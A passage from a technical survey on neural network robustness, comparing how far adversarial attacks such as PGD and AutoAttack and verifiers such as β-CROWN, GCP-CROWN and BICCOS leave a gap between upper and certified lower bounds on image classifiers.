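This holds when the new runs add to the old ones. Replacing the old runs can raise U, because a different step size or random seed leads to different points. Even extra steps can make the attack miss an adversarial example if it tests only its final point. On the toy network, steps of 0.2 from t = 0.05 reach 0.45 after two steps, which is an adversarial example, and 0.65 after three, which is not. Testing every point along the way avoids this problem and adds almost no computation, because computing the gradient at a point already requires running the network there.

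The weakest attack takes no steps and tests only the original image. Its U is the number of correctly classified images, which is a valid but usually loose bound. For a small MNIST network, Chiu and colleagues report 79% accuracy and a PGD bound of 54% at an ℓ2 radius of 1, so PGD tightens the bound by 25 percentage points.

### What makes a bound wrong or incomparable

Each adversarial example needs a check that is separate from the attack code, because invalid points can push U below R. The check measures the saved point's distance from the original image, confirms that every pixel is in the valid range, and runs the original network on the point again. It should use the point exactly as the attack found it, since saving it as an 8-bit image rounds every pixel, which changes the point. The check also needs a stated tolerance for floating-point rounding error.

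When a network normalizes its inputs, the perturbation is easy to apply at the wrong scale. Many networks subtract an average from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a perturbation of 2/255 (about 0.008) in pixel values becomes 0.031 after normalization. An attack that applies 0.031 to the raw pixels searches a ball four times too wide, and its U may be too low. If it instead applies 0.008 after normalization, the ball is four times too narrow, and U is still valid but loose. Normalization also affects comparisons between papers. Wang and colleagues had to obtain another team's results for one network privately because the two teams normalized its inputs differently.

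Clipping also changes the set of inputs being tested. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues clip the ball to pixel values between 0 and 1. An example in the documentation for MathWorks' MATLAB function *verifyNetworkRobustness* adds and subtracts the perturbation without clipping, so a pixel at the end of its range can leave it. Either choice works if the attack and the verifier both use it. If only the verifier clips, the attack may find points outside the clipped ball, which the verifier does not cover.

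The attack and the verifier must also consider the same wrong classes. The MathWorks function normally reports an image as violated if any wrong class has an adversarial example, but the user can restrict the check to a single class. Certifying an image against one wrong class is easier than certifying it against all of them, so the number of single-class certificates can exceed a U computed over all classes without contradiction.

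A bound covers only the images that the attack ran on. Wang and colleagues found that another team's published score for one network came from a selection of 100 images, and they got a different result when they ran the same command on their own 200 images. Percentages also need the same denominator to be comparable. If a network classifies 960 of 1,000 images correctly and 842 of those survive the attack, U is 84.2% of all the images but 87.7% of the correctly classified ones.

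### Sampling error

U has no sampling error on a fixed set of images. Wang and colleagues report a PGD bound of 65.0% for one CIFAR-10 network on the first 200 test images, so no sound verifier can certify more than 130 of them.

Reading 65% as a rate for all images of this kind is a different claim, because another 200 images would give a somewhat different figure. If the images are a random sample, the standard error is

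√(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 72%. A sound verifier that certifies 68% of a different 200 images would therefore not contradict the bound. With 1,000 images the standard error falls to 1.5 points, and with 10,000 to 0.5.

This error comes from the choice of images, so more restarts do not reduce it. It affects the gap between U and V less when both are measured on the same images than when they are measured on separate samples, which would add their sampling errors together. Every certified image also survives the attack, so the gap is the proportion of images that are neither certified nor successfully attacked. If there are 37 such images out of 200, the gap is 18.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7.

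### Attacking first and verifying the survivors

Running the attack first can save a lot of verification time. Wang and colleagues, in their comparison on 200 images, ran the verifiers only on images that the network classified correctly and that survived a 200-step PGD attack. They estimate that SDP-FO, a verifier based on semidefinite programming, would need 5,400 hours of GPU time for 200 images, or 27 hours per image. With a bound of 65%, skipping the 70 images that fail either check would save about 1,900 hours.

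The filter doesn't change how many images a sound verifier certifies, but it changes the average time per image because it removes images on which the verifier might have run until its time limit. Average times are therefore comparable only between experiments that use the same filter.

An attack also makes the results easier to interpret. In one MathWorks example, bound propagation without a PGD attack certifies 38 of 500 digit images at a perturbation of 0.1, and it is unknown how many of the other 462 are robust. Another example, with a different network and a perturbation of 0.01, combines the bound-propagation method CROWN with 100 PGD restarts. Of 20 images, it certifies 4, finds violations for 13 and leaves 3 unproven. U is 20 − 13 = 7, so between 4 and 7 of the images are robust, and only the 3 unproven ones need a slower verifier or a stronger attack.

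The verifier can continue the search for counterexamples. When a relaxation gives a negative lower bound, the input that minimizes the relaxed problem is a candidate, and the verifier can run the real network on it. If the margin there is positive, the candidate is an artifact of the relaxation, and the verifier splits the problem further.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, use this test to choose which case to explore next. Their verifier scores an unsolved case higher the further its lower bound lies below zero and the more splits led to it, since more splits leave less relaxation error. It favors high-scoring cases but still explores some others, and stops at the first real counterexample. If there is none, it works through all the cases and can still complete the proof. On 552 verification problems, it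 ran up to 15.2 times faster than existing verifiers on MNIST and up to 24.7 times faster on CIFAR-10.

Any counterexample that a verifier finds in this way is as good as one from PGD if it passes the same validity check. Removing the corresponding image from the survivors lowers U, so the final bound can be tighter than the one from the initial attack.

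## How many adversarial examples PGD misses

U exceeds R by the number of non-robust images that the attack missed. Finding that number requires a complete verifier to determine whether each image that survived the attack is robust. Tjeng and colleagues did this for several MNIST networks in work first published in 2017 and revised in 2019.

### Measuring the misses exactly

Their verifier turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. An unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output a gets an extra variable s, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

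- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u·s
- a ≤ z − l(1 − s)

The constraints force a to be zero when s = 0 and to equal z when s = 1, so the two cases reproduce the ReLU exactly. If s could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would describe the triangle relaxation instead. The solver either finds a point in the ball where a wrong class outscores the correct one or proves that none exists.

The solver had 1,200 seconds per image. For five of the eleven networks that was enough to settle all 10,000 test images. One of the five is the fully connected network whose gap of 638 images split into 567 and 71. The other four share a convolutional design, but each has its own weights, trained for the ε in its row:

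| ε | PGD error | Exact error | Earlier certified bound | Missed by PGD | Verifier looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 0.27 points | 1.44 points |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 1.14 points | 6.82 points |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 3.09 points | 9.24 points |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 9.76 points | 13.51 points |

At ε = 0.4, U is 6,078 images, R is 5,102 and V is 3,751. Of the 2,327 images in the gap between U and V, 976 (42%) have adversarial examples that PGD failed to find. At ε = 0.1, such images make up only 16% of the gap.

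These error rates include images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. At ε = 0.4, those make up 26.13% of the test set, so only 22.85% of the images are classified correctly but have an adversarial example. PGD missed the adversarial examples for 43% of these images, compared with 11% at ε = 0.1. The four rows describe four different networks, so differences in training, as well as in ε, may have contributed to the trend.

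When the solver times out on some images, the number of adversarial examples PGD missed is known only within a range. The range is narrow for two CIFAR-10 networks. PGD missed between 1.61 and 1.97 percentage points on one and between 0.77 and 1.08 on the other. The range is much wider for an MNIST network on which PGD found errors for 11.51% of images. The solver found errors for 14.36% and proved that the true figure was at most 30.81%. An earlier verifier had certified 372 of the images on which the solver timed out, which lowers the upper bound to 27.09%. PGD therefore missed between 2.85 and 15.58 percentage points.

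### Why PGD misses examples near the edge of the ball

Tjeng and colleagues also looked at which examples PGD misses. They sorted the non-robust images by the distance to the nearest adversarial example, in bins 0.01 wide, and attacked each image from one random starting point. PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest example was close to the original image, and its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε. (A network trained to keep its adversarial examples near the edge could therefore look robust, a possibility that they point out themselves.)

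Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of an adversarial example, the set of starting points from which its steps lead to that example. If an adversarial example lies close to the original input, there are usually many others further out, and their basins together cover much of the ball. If the nearest one lies just inside the edge of the ball, there may be only a small region of adversarial examples to find.

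A network with one input t, original value 0 and ε = 1 shows the effect. Let the margin be

h(t) = 0.5 + 0.3t − 4.5·ReLU(t − 0.8).

The margin is 0.2 at the left end of the ball (t = −1), rises to 0.74 at t = 0.8, then drops steeply to −0.1 at the right end (t = 1). The adversarial examples lie between about t = 0.976 and t = 1. PGD with small steps reaches them only if it starts to the right of t = 0.8, in the last tenth of the ball. From anywhere else it moves left and stops at t = −1, a local minimum where the prediction is still correct. With ten random restarts, there is a 35% chance that every one fails.

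When ε is raised to 1.5, the nearest adversarial example is still at distance 0.976, but it is now well inside the ball. PGD finds an adversarial example from 23% of the starting points, so ten restarts all fail only 7% of the time.

PGD can find even a small adversarial region if the gradient leads there. A small region is hard to find when the slope of the margin leads PGD away from it over most of the ball, as in the example above.

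Running PGD for longer often makes no difference, because an attack with a fixed step size can cycle through the same points, as it did on the toy network with steps of 0.3. Plain PGD is deterministic after its random start, so if it returns to a point it has visited, it will repeat the same steps forever. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that this happens often on the boundary of the ℓ∞ ball, where the attack steps outside and the projection puts it back. On five ImageNet networks, stopping at the first repeated point cut the number of gradient steps by 42% to 92% and left U unchanged. Successful attacks typically took about three steps.

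A PGD run that enters a cycle will fail, but a run from another starting point may still succeed. Doldo and colleagues tested jumping to a new random start whenever a cycle appeared, using seven networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With 500 steps in total per image, the jumps lowered U by at most 0.34 percentage points. Tightening the bound substantially on these networks requires a different loss or a different kind of search.

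### Vanishing and misleading gradients

The cross-entropy loss can fail because of rounding. With two classes, its gradient is, up to sign, the gradient of the margin multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. At a margin of 10, that probability is about 0.000045, which does no harm because sign steps ignore the size of the gradient. But if all the network's scores are multiplied by 100, the margin becomes 1,000, the probability rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. This scaling leaves every prediction unchanged, so R stays the same, but U may rise a great deal.

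This has happened with a published defence, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed. For one CIFAR-10 network, the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the same attack far more successful. They propose a loss that does not depend on the scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

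DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

where z_y is the correct class's score. Scores of 5 for the correct class and 4 and 1 for the others give −0.25, and so do scores of 500, 400 and 100. The loss turns positive only when the prediction is wrong.

PGD can also miss adversarial examples when gradients don't vanish. A network has gradient masking when there are adversarial examples nearby but its gradients don't lead an attack to them. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* describes a recent case, in which classifiers trained with reinforcement learning had smaller input gradients than those trained in the usual way, and the gradient's direction changed more from one PGD step to the next. When the direction keeps changing, the steps partly cancel out. If successive directions were unrelated, 100 steps of length 0.01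 would typically move the attack a distance of about 0.1, while the same steps in a straight line would cover 1. A high U from PGD is therefore weak evidence that such a network is robust.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks with different weaknesses into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each network. Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a targeted form of DLR against nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps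 those that help, so it needs no gradients.

The percentages below show how many images survive each attack, and all four together, on three networks:

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, vanishing gradient | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| CIFAR-10, second network | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
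| MNIST, trained for certification | 95.32% | 94.88% | 96.84% | 93.97% | 93.96% |

The network in the first row, on which PGD had failed, classifies 81.30% of unperturbed images correctly, so the cross-entropy attack had found hardly any of its adversarial examples. FAB failed completely on the second network, but the other three attacks lowered U to 18.50%.

The MNIST network also had a verified lower bound of 93.32%. The paper that introduced the network had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, 3.06 points above that bound. AutoAttack reduced the gap to 0.64 points. At least 79% of the original gap therefore came from missed adversarial examples, and a better verifier could not have closed that part.

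AutoAttack gave a lower U than the original papers for all but one of 49 networks from published defences. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The original papers used attacks of varying quality and sometimes only part of the test set, so these drops do not measure PGD alone. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which had been obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

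More recent comparisons run PGD and AutoAttack on the same networks. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also tests T-MIFPE, a loss designed to reduce rounding error in the gradient. Its results make it possible to separate the effect of a better loss from the effect of the other attacks:

| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
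|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 86.82% | 86.59% | 82.93% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 45.75% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.18% | 60.09% | 60.04% |

The new loss alone achieves nearly all of the reduction on the two CIFAR-10 networks but almost none on the MNIST network. Following the gradient more accurately doesn't help if the gradient doesn't lead to adversarial examples. Croce and Hein had tested a network with the same clean accuracy and AutoAttack result. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered its accuracy to 83.07% on its own, while neither version of Auto-PGD got it below 86%.

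The drop in U varies widely between networks. For one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a drop of almost nine points. With 1,000 steps, Doldo and colleagues came within one point of published attack-ensemble results on all but one of their ImageNet networks, within three points on CIFAR-10 and within seven on CIFAR-100.

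They also argue that plain PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD, but this claim deserves some caution. For one CIFAR-10 network, they report that 69.35% of images survive Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and five restarts. Croce and Hein had reported 61.74% for the same network, ε and loss with a single run of 100 steps. An attack with a larger budget should not do almost eight points worse, so the two set-ups probably differed. Plain PGD gave 62.01%, which makes it stronger than Auto-PGD by the first figure but slightly weaker by the second.

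### Searching over activation patterns

All of these attacks search by moving a point through the input space. A ReLU network allows another kind of search, because fixing every ReLU as on or off makes the network linear. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searches over these on-off patterns. An earlier paper, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019), also attacked ReLU networks without gradient descent and found that PGD sometimes overstated robustness significantly.

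Zhang and colleagues' BaB-Attack runs two searches in parallel. One starts with the whole problem and uses branch and bound, splitting on several ReLUs at once. It then randomly picks a limited number of the cases that its lower bounds cannot rule out, favouring those with the most negative bounds, and splits them again. Because an attack, unlike a verifier, does not have to deal with every case, it can ignore most of them and go deep quickly.

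The other search starts from many points that PGD has pushed close to a misclassification and compares which ReLUs are on or off at each. If a ReLU has the same state at most of them, the search fixes it to its state at the point it is trying to improve. A mixed-integer solver determines the states of the remaining ReLUs. The resulting problem is much smaller than the original, and its solution can lie in a linear region that PGD never reached.

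To test this on difficult cases, Zhang and colleagues first ran AutoAttack and two strong versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps from 500 starting points. They then ran the α,β-CROWN verifier on the survivors. The images that were left make up the gap:

| Network | ε | V | U before BaB-Attack | Gap | Newly attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 8,171 | 8,218 | 47 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 6,746 | 7,362 | 616 | 32 |
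| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 4,748 | 4,899 | 151 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 4,965 | 5,230 | 265 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 4,435 | 5,349 | 914 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 900 | 2,107 | 1,207 | 26 |

BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for 88 of the 3,200 unsettled images. On network A, the new examples accounted for 43% of the gap, so a substantial share of it came from examples that PGD had missed even with half a million gradient steps per image. On the other five networks, the new examples barely reduced the gap. It is still unknown whether the remaining 3,112 images have adversarial examples.

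The near misses mattered most. On network B, the search from the top found six adversarial examples by itself and 31 with the search from near misses added. PGD had apparently come close to many of these examples without reaching them. Running PGD again from the near misses didn't help, because PGD or a stronger method had already produced those points.

BaB-Attack is slow. Its successful runs took an average of 36 seconds on network A and 167 on network B, with a limit of one hour per image, so it makes sense only for images on which faster attacks have failed. It also fits well into a verifier that already computes the lower bounds, and Zhang reports in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* that α,β-CROWN now includes it.

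### How much room is left above the best attacks

Researchers can still compare attacks with one another on networks too large for a complete verifier. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack does not show how close its result is to the worst case.

They use attacks that look for the nearest adversarial example instead of any example within a fixed ε. If the nearest one found lies at distance d, the image survives the attack for every ε below d, so one run gives U for all values of ε. For each image they take the smallest distance found by any of seven attacks, which gives the lowest U those attacks can achieve together. They then score other attacks by how closely their U matches this lowest U over the whole range of ε, with 100% for a perfect match.

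Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with their largest combination of attacks on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks that they had not used to design their combinations. For the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7%. The largest combination scored between 99.1% and 99.9% and did at least as well as AutoAttack on ten of the 13 networks. The differences were larger for the ℓ2 norm. AutoAttack's score fell to 93.7% on one ImageNet network, where the largest combination scored 98.4%. AutoAttack works at one ε at a time, so Scionis and colleagues estimated its curve by interpolating between ten values, which makes differences of a few tenths of a point hard to interpret.

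These scores compare each attack with the best known attack, and R may be lower still. All seven attacks in the pool follow gradients, so they could share the weakness that Square Attack exposed on MNIST. An attack could score 100% and still miss every adversarial example that the rest of the pool misses.

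## What the gap shows about a verifier

If the networks and the attack stay fixed while the verifier changes, any rise in V comes from the verifier. A better verifier could raise V by at most U − V, and a later verifier or a stronger attack often shows how much of that increase was possible.

### Six verifiers on seven networks

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues put six verifiers side by side on the seven networks whose PGD bounds appeared earlier. These are the numbers of images certified, out of the first 1,000 in each test set:

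| Verifier | MNIST 6×100 | MNIST 9×100 | MNIST 6×200 | MNIST 9×200 | MNIST ConvSmall | MNIST ConvBig | CIFAR-10 ConvSmall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 182 | 292 | 259 | 162 | 652 | 359 |
| Triangle linear program | 201 | 223 | 344 | 307 | 242 | 743 | 373 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 269 | 477 | 392 | 274 | 691 | 390 |
| RefineZono | 312 | 304 | 341 | 316 | 179 | 648 | 347 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 384 | 601 | 528 | 436 | 771 | 398 |
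| kPoly | 441 | 369 | 574 | 506 | 347 | 736 | 399 |
| PGD bound (U) | 842 | 820 | 901 | 911 | 746 | 831 | 482 |

DeepPoly is a fast propagation method that, like CROWN, bounds each ReLU between two lines. The triangle linear program solves the full triangle relaxation to bound every neuron. RefineZono combines propagation with linear and mixed-integer programming, and kPoly relaxes several ReLUs in a layer together. The paper's new methods are FastC2V and OptC2V.

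The triangle linear program certifies only 201 images on the 6×100 network. The attack failed on 842 (U, in the last row), so a better verifier could potentially certify up to 641 more. Without U, a reader might attribute the low count to the network, since few images can be certified on a fragile network. OptC2V leaves much less room for improvement on ConvBig, where it certifies 771 images and no sound verifier could add more than 60.

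The stronger methods are also much slower. On 6×100, DeepPoly takes 0.7 seconds per image and OptC2V takes 137. On 9×200, OptC2V takes almost an hour per image.

### The convex relaxation barrier

DeepPoly certifies fewer images than the triangle linear program on every network because it solves a loosened version of that program. Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that this is true of all the fast propagation methods, so none of them can produce a better bound than the program itself. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Faster hardware and better tuning can bring a propagation method up to the barrier but not past it. On the 6×100 network, the barrier is 201 images, 641 below the PGD bound.

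The barrier exists because the triangle relaxation looks at a ReLU's input as a single number and ignores where that number came from. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1, and the margin

h = 0.5 + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The first ReLU is stable and passes x₂ + 1 through. The second receives a number between −2 and 2, so the triangle allows its output y to be as high as

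y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2.

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the real output is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows 1. The relaxed margin there is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, so the verifier can't certify the instance, even though the true minimum margin is 0.5.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues relax the weighted sum and the ReLU together, using the known range of each input to the sum. For this neuron, their relaxation replaces the triangle's upper side with two inequalities:

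y ≤ x₁ + 1 and y ≤ x₂ + 1.

The triangle's limit is the average of these two limits. The smaller of two numbers is never above their average, so the new relaxation is at least as tight everywhere. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, it forces y to be 0. Since y is at most x₂ + 1, the relaxed margin never falls below 0.5, which is the exact answer.

The difference grows with the number of inputs. If a neuron adds up n inputs, half of them at 1 and half at −1, the sum is zero and so is the real output. The triangle relaxation allows an output as high as n/2, while the joint relaxation allows only 0. The joint relaxation is the tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron given only a range for each input.

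A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many of these inequalities, but a verifier needs only a few of them. Given any point in the relaxed problem, the paper's algorithm finds the inequality that the point violates most, or confirms that there is none, in time proportional to the number of inputs. OptC2V solves the triangle linear program, adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron, and solves again, for three rounds. FastC2V, which takes less compute, runs DeepPoly once, swaps in a new upper line wherever the solution violates an inequality, and runs the propagation again.

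Even the faster version certifies more images than the full triangle linear program on six of the seven networks. On 9×200, it certifies 392 images at 57 seconds per image, while the linear program certifies 307 at 47 minutes per image. OptC2V's 429 certificates on 6×100 prove that at least 228 of the 641 images in the older method's gap are robust, and that the older method failed to certify them because of its relaxation.

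### Getting past the barrier by splitting

Branch and bound can also get a verifier past the barrier, without a tighter relaxation. β-CROWN (Wang et al., 2021) keeps a relaxation no tighter than the triangle for each ReLU and splits the instance into a very large number of cases. The barrier still applies to each case, but fewer ReLUs in it need relaxing.

Propagation methods such as CROWN could treat a split ReLU as linear, but they could not exclude the inputs that belong to the other case.

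Suppose x and y lie between −1 and 1, the case requires x − y ≥ 0, and the verifier must find the minimum of x − y + 0.5. Over the whole square the minimum is −1.5, at x = −1 and y = 1, which violates the case's constraint. β-CROWN subtracts β(x − y) from the expression, with β ≥ 0. Inside the case this can only lower the value or leave it unchanged, so the new expression's minimum over the whole square is still a valid lower bound for the case. With β = 1 the expression equals 0.5 everywhere, which is the true minimum for the case.

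Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve all its β values by gradient ascent on a GPU and stop at any point without becoming unsound. On one CIFAR-10 network from the 2020 verification competition, β-CROWN explored an average of 208,000 branches per instance in about two minutes.

Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on the seven networks in the table above, with their own PGD bounds:

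| Network | Best V, 2020 | U, 2020 | Gap | V, β-CROWN | U, 2021 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 441 | 842 | 401 | 699 | 842 | 143 |
| MNIST 9×100 | 384 | 820 | 436 | 620 | 820 | 200 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 601 | 901 | 300 | 774 | 901 | 127 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 528 | 911 | 383 | 735 | 911 | 176 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 436 | 746 | 310 | 727 | 732 | 5 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 771 | 831 | 60 | 793 | 804 | 11 |
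| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 399 | 482 | 83 | 463 | 481 | 18 |

The new figures split most of the old gaps into their two parts. On MNIST ConvSmall, the 2020 gap was 310 images, almost all of them robust images that the best earlier verifier failed to certify. β-CROWN certified 291 more images than that verifier, and the stronger attack removed 14 from U, which leaves 5 unsettled.

ConvBig turned out differently. Of its 60 images, at least 22 were robust but OptC2V had failed to certify them, and at least 27 had adversarial examples that the first attack had missed. A perfect verifier could therefore have certified at most 33 more images, rather than the 60 that seemed possible from the 2020 table.

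The four fully connected networks still have between 127 and 200 unsettled images each, even though β-CROWN was supplemented with a mixed-integer solver on them. The solver took 80% of the time budget and computed tighter ranges for some of the neurons before the splitting began. The PGD bounds for these networks haven't changed, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the unsettled images are robust and how many have adversarial examples that PGD missed.

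### One benchmark from 2021 to 2024

Researchers have tested several generations of verifiers on another set of seven networks, from the paper that introduced SDP-FO, the slow verifier based on semidefinite programming. One network classifies MNIST digits at ε = 0.3 and six classify CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 2/255. Most of the seven were trained on attacked images. This method, called adversarial training, tends to make a network robust but hard to certify.

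Two later verifiers build on β-CROWN. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, and *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduced BICCOS. The table gives scores as percentages of all test images. Each method's scores come from the paper that introduced it, except PRIMA's, which come from the β-CROWN paper. PRIMA, the oldest of the four, is a successor to kPoly that also relaxes several neurons together. The BICCOS paper lists it as ERAN.

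| Network | PRIMA | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | PGD bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 44.5 | 70.5 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 41.5 | 44.0 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 37.5 | 41.5 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 48.5 | 50.5 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 38.0 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
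| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 62.0 | 63.5 |

These comparisons depend on the papers using the same images. Wang and colleagues used 200 test images per network (the first 200 for CIFAR-10), and the GCP-CROWN paper also reports 200. All three papers give identical PGD bounds for all seven networks, so the later ones probably reused both the images and the bounds. SDP-FO's own scores don't belong in the table, because its published 43.4% on the MNIST network can't come from 200 images: 43.4% of 200 is 86.8, which isn't a whole number.

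**GCP-CROWN** adds cutting planes, or cuts. A cut is a linear inequality that holds for every real behaviour of the network but rules out some behaviours that only the relaxation allows. The cut y ≤ x₂ + 1 in the two-input example involves a single neuron and its inputs, but in GCP-CROWN cuts can link neurons in any layers and can include the variables that record whether a ReLU is on or off. GCP-CROWN handles a cut much as β-CROWN handles a split, using a multiplier that it can tune by gradient ascent.

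The cuts come from a commercial mixed-integer solver. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that such solvers sometimes solved instances on which specialised verifiers ran out of time, with very little splitting. They turned off the solver's splitting and used it only to produce cuts on the CPU, while bound propagation ran on the GPU and added new cuts as they became available.

GCP-CROWN needed about 2,600 branches on average on the network where β-CROWN had needed 208,000, and the average time fell from 118 seconds to 4. On a set of 30 instances from the 2021 competition, the PGD upper bound was 27. The best competitors had certified 11 of these instances, and GCP-CROWN certified 23.

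The solver is also the method's weak point, because on large networks it may produce no cuts before time runs out. **BICCOS** gets its cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the case in which ReLUs 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on. If s is 1 for a ReLU that is on and 0 for one that is off, this gives the cut

s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1.

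On its own, this cut doesn't help the same search, because the remaining cases are exactly those where ReLU 1 or ReLU 3 is on, and they already satisfy it. So BICCOS tries the proof again with fewer conditions, dropping the splits that improved the bound least. If the proof still works with only ReLU 3 off, the cut becomes s₃ ≥ 1, which tightens the bound in cases where the verifier has never split ReLU 3. BICCOS can also begin with several shallow searches that split different ReLUs and share their cuts.

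It needs no solver for any of this, so it runs on networks with up to 31.6 million parameters. On one set of large networks for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, it certified 140 instances and β-CROWN certified 135, against a PGD upper bound of 157.

Small differences between the table's columns deserve some caution. Zhou and colleagues reran both older methods to reduce the influence of hardware. β-CROWN's score on CNN-B-Adv rose from 46.5% to 47.5%, while GCP-CROWN's score on the MNIST network fell from 72.0% to 70.5%, half a point below β-CROWN's new score there. A difference of one or two points is only two to four images and could come from a different machine or time limit. BICCOS's gain on CNN-B-Adv is more solid. It certified 54.5%, compared with 49.0% for GCP-CROWN in the reruns, using the same branching rule.

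The MNIST network has the most informative result. BICCOS certifies 75.5% of the images in its default setting, which chooses automatically whether to use solver cuts and several searches. In the basic setting, which uses neither, it certifies 76.5%, equal to the PGD bound. The default setting probably scores lower because the extra work used up time on a few images. If BICCOS and PGD were run on the same 200 images, exactly 153 are robust, and PGD found adversarial examples for the other 47.

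This also explains the older gaps on that network. PRIMA certified 89 images, so it failed to certify 64 robust ones, and β-CROWN failed to certify 12. Nobody could have known this in 2021, because those 12 images could also have had adversarial examples that the attack missed. The gap on CNN-B-Adv is still unexplained. BICCOS certifies 109 images and the attack found no adversarial example for 130, so each of the remaining 21 may be robust or may have an adversarial example that the attack missed.

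### The same verifiers under ℓ2 perturbations

A small gap in one norm does not guarantee a small gap in another. The methods above were designed around the ℓ∞ ball, which is a box, and they do badly with an ℓ2 ball. Chiu and colleagues explain why in their paper on SDP-CROWN, a verifier for ℓ2 perturbations.

Bound propagation needs a separate range for each input to construct its lines for each ReLU, so it encloses the ℓ2 ball in a box. A ball of radius ρ fits in a box that extends ρ from the centre along each axis, but the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where n is the number of inputs. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so the corners are 28 times as far from the centre.

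A small example shows the cost. Let the original input be 0, let ρ = 1, and consider

f = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂).

Because ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, this equals −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2. Bound propagation keeps the first part and replaces the second with its lowest value in the box, which is −1. But in the ball, |x₁| + |x₂| is at most √2, so the second part can be replaced with −0.71 instead. The first part is also at least −0.71 in the ball, so the final bound is −1.71 using the box and −1.41, the true minimum, using the ball. With n ReLUs instead of two, the replacement value is −n/2 for the box and −√n/2 for the ball, which differ by a factor of √n.

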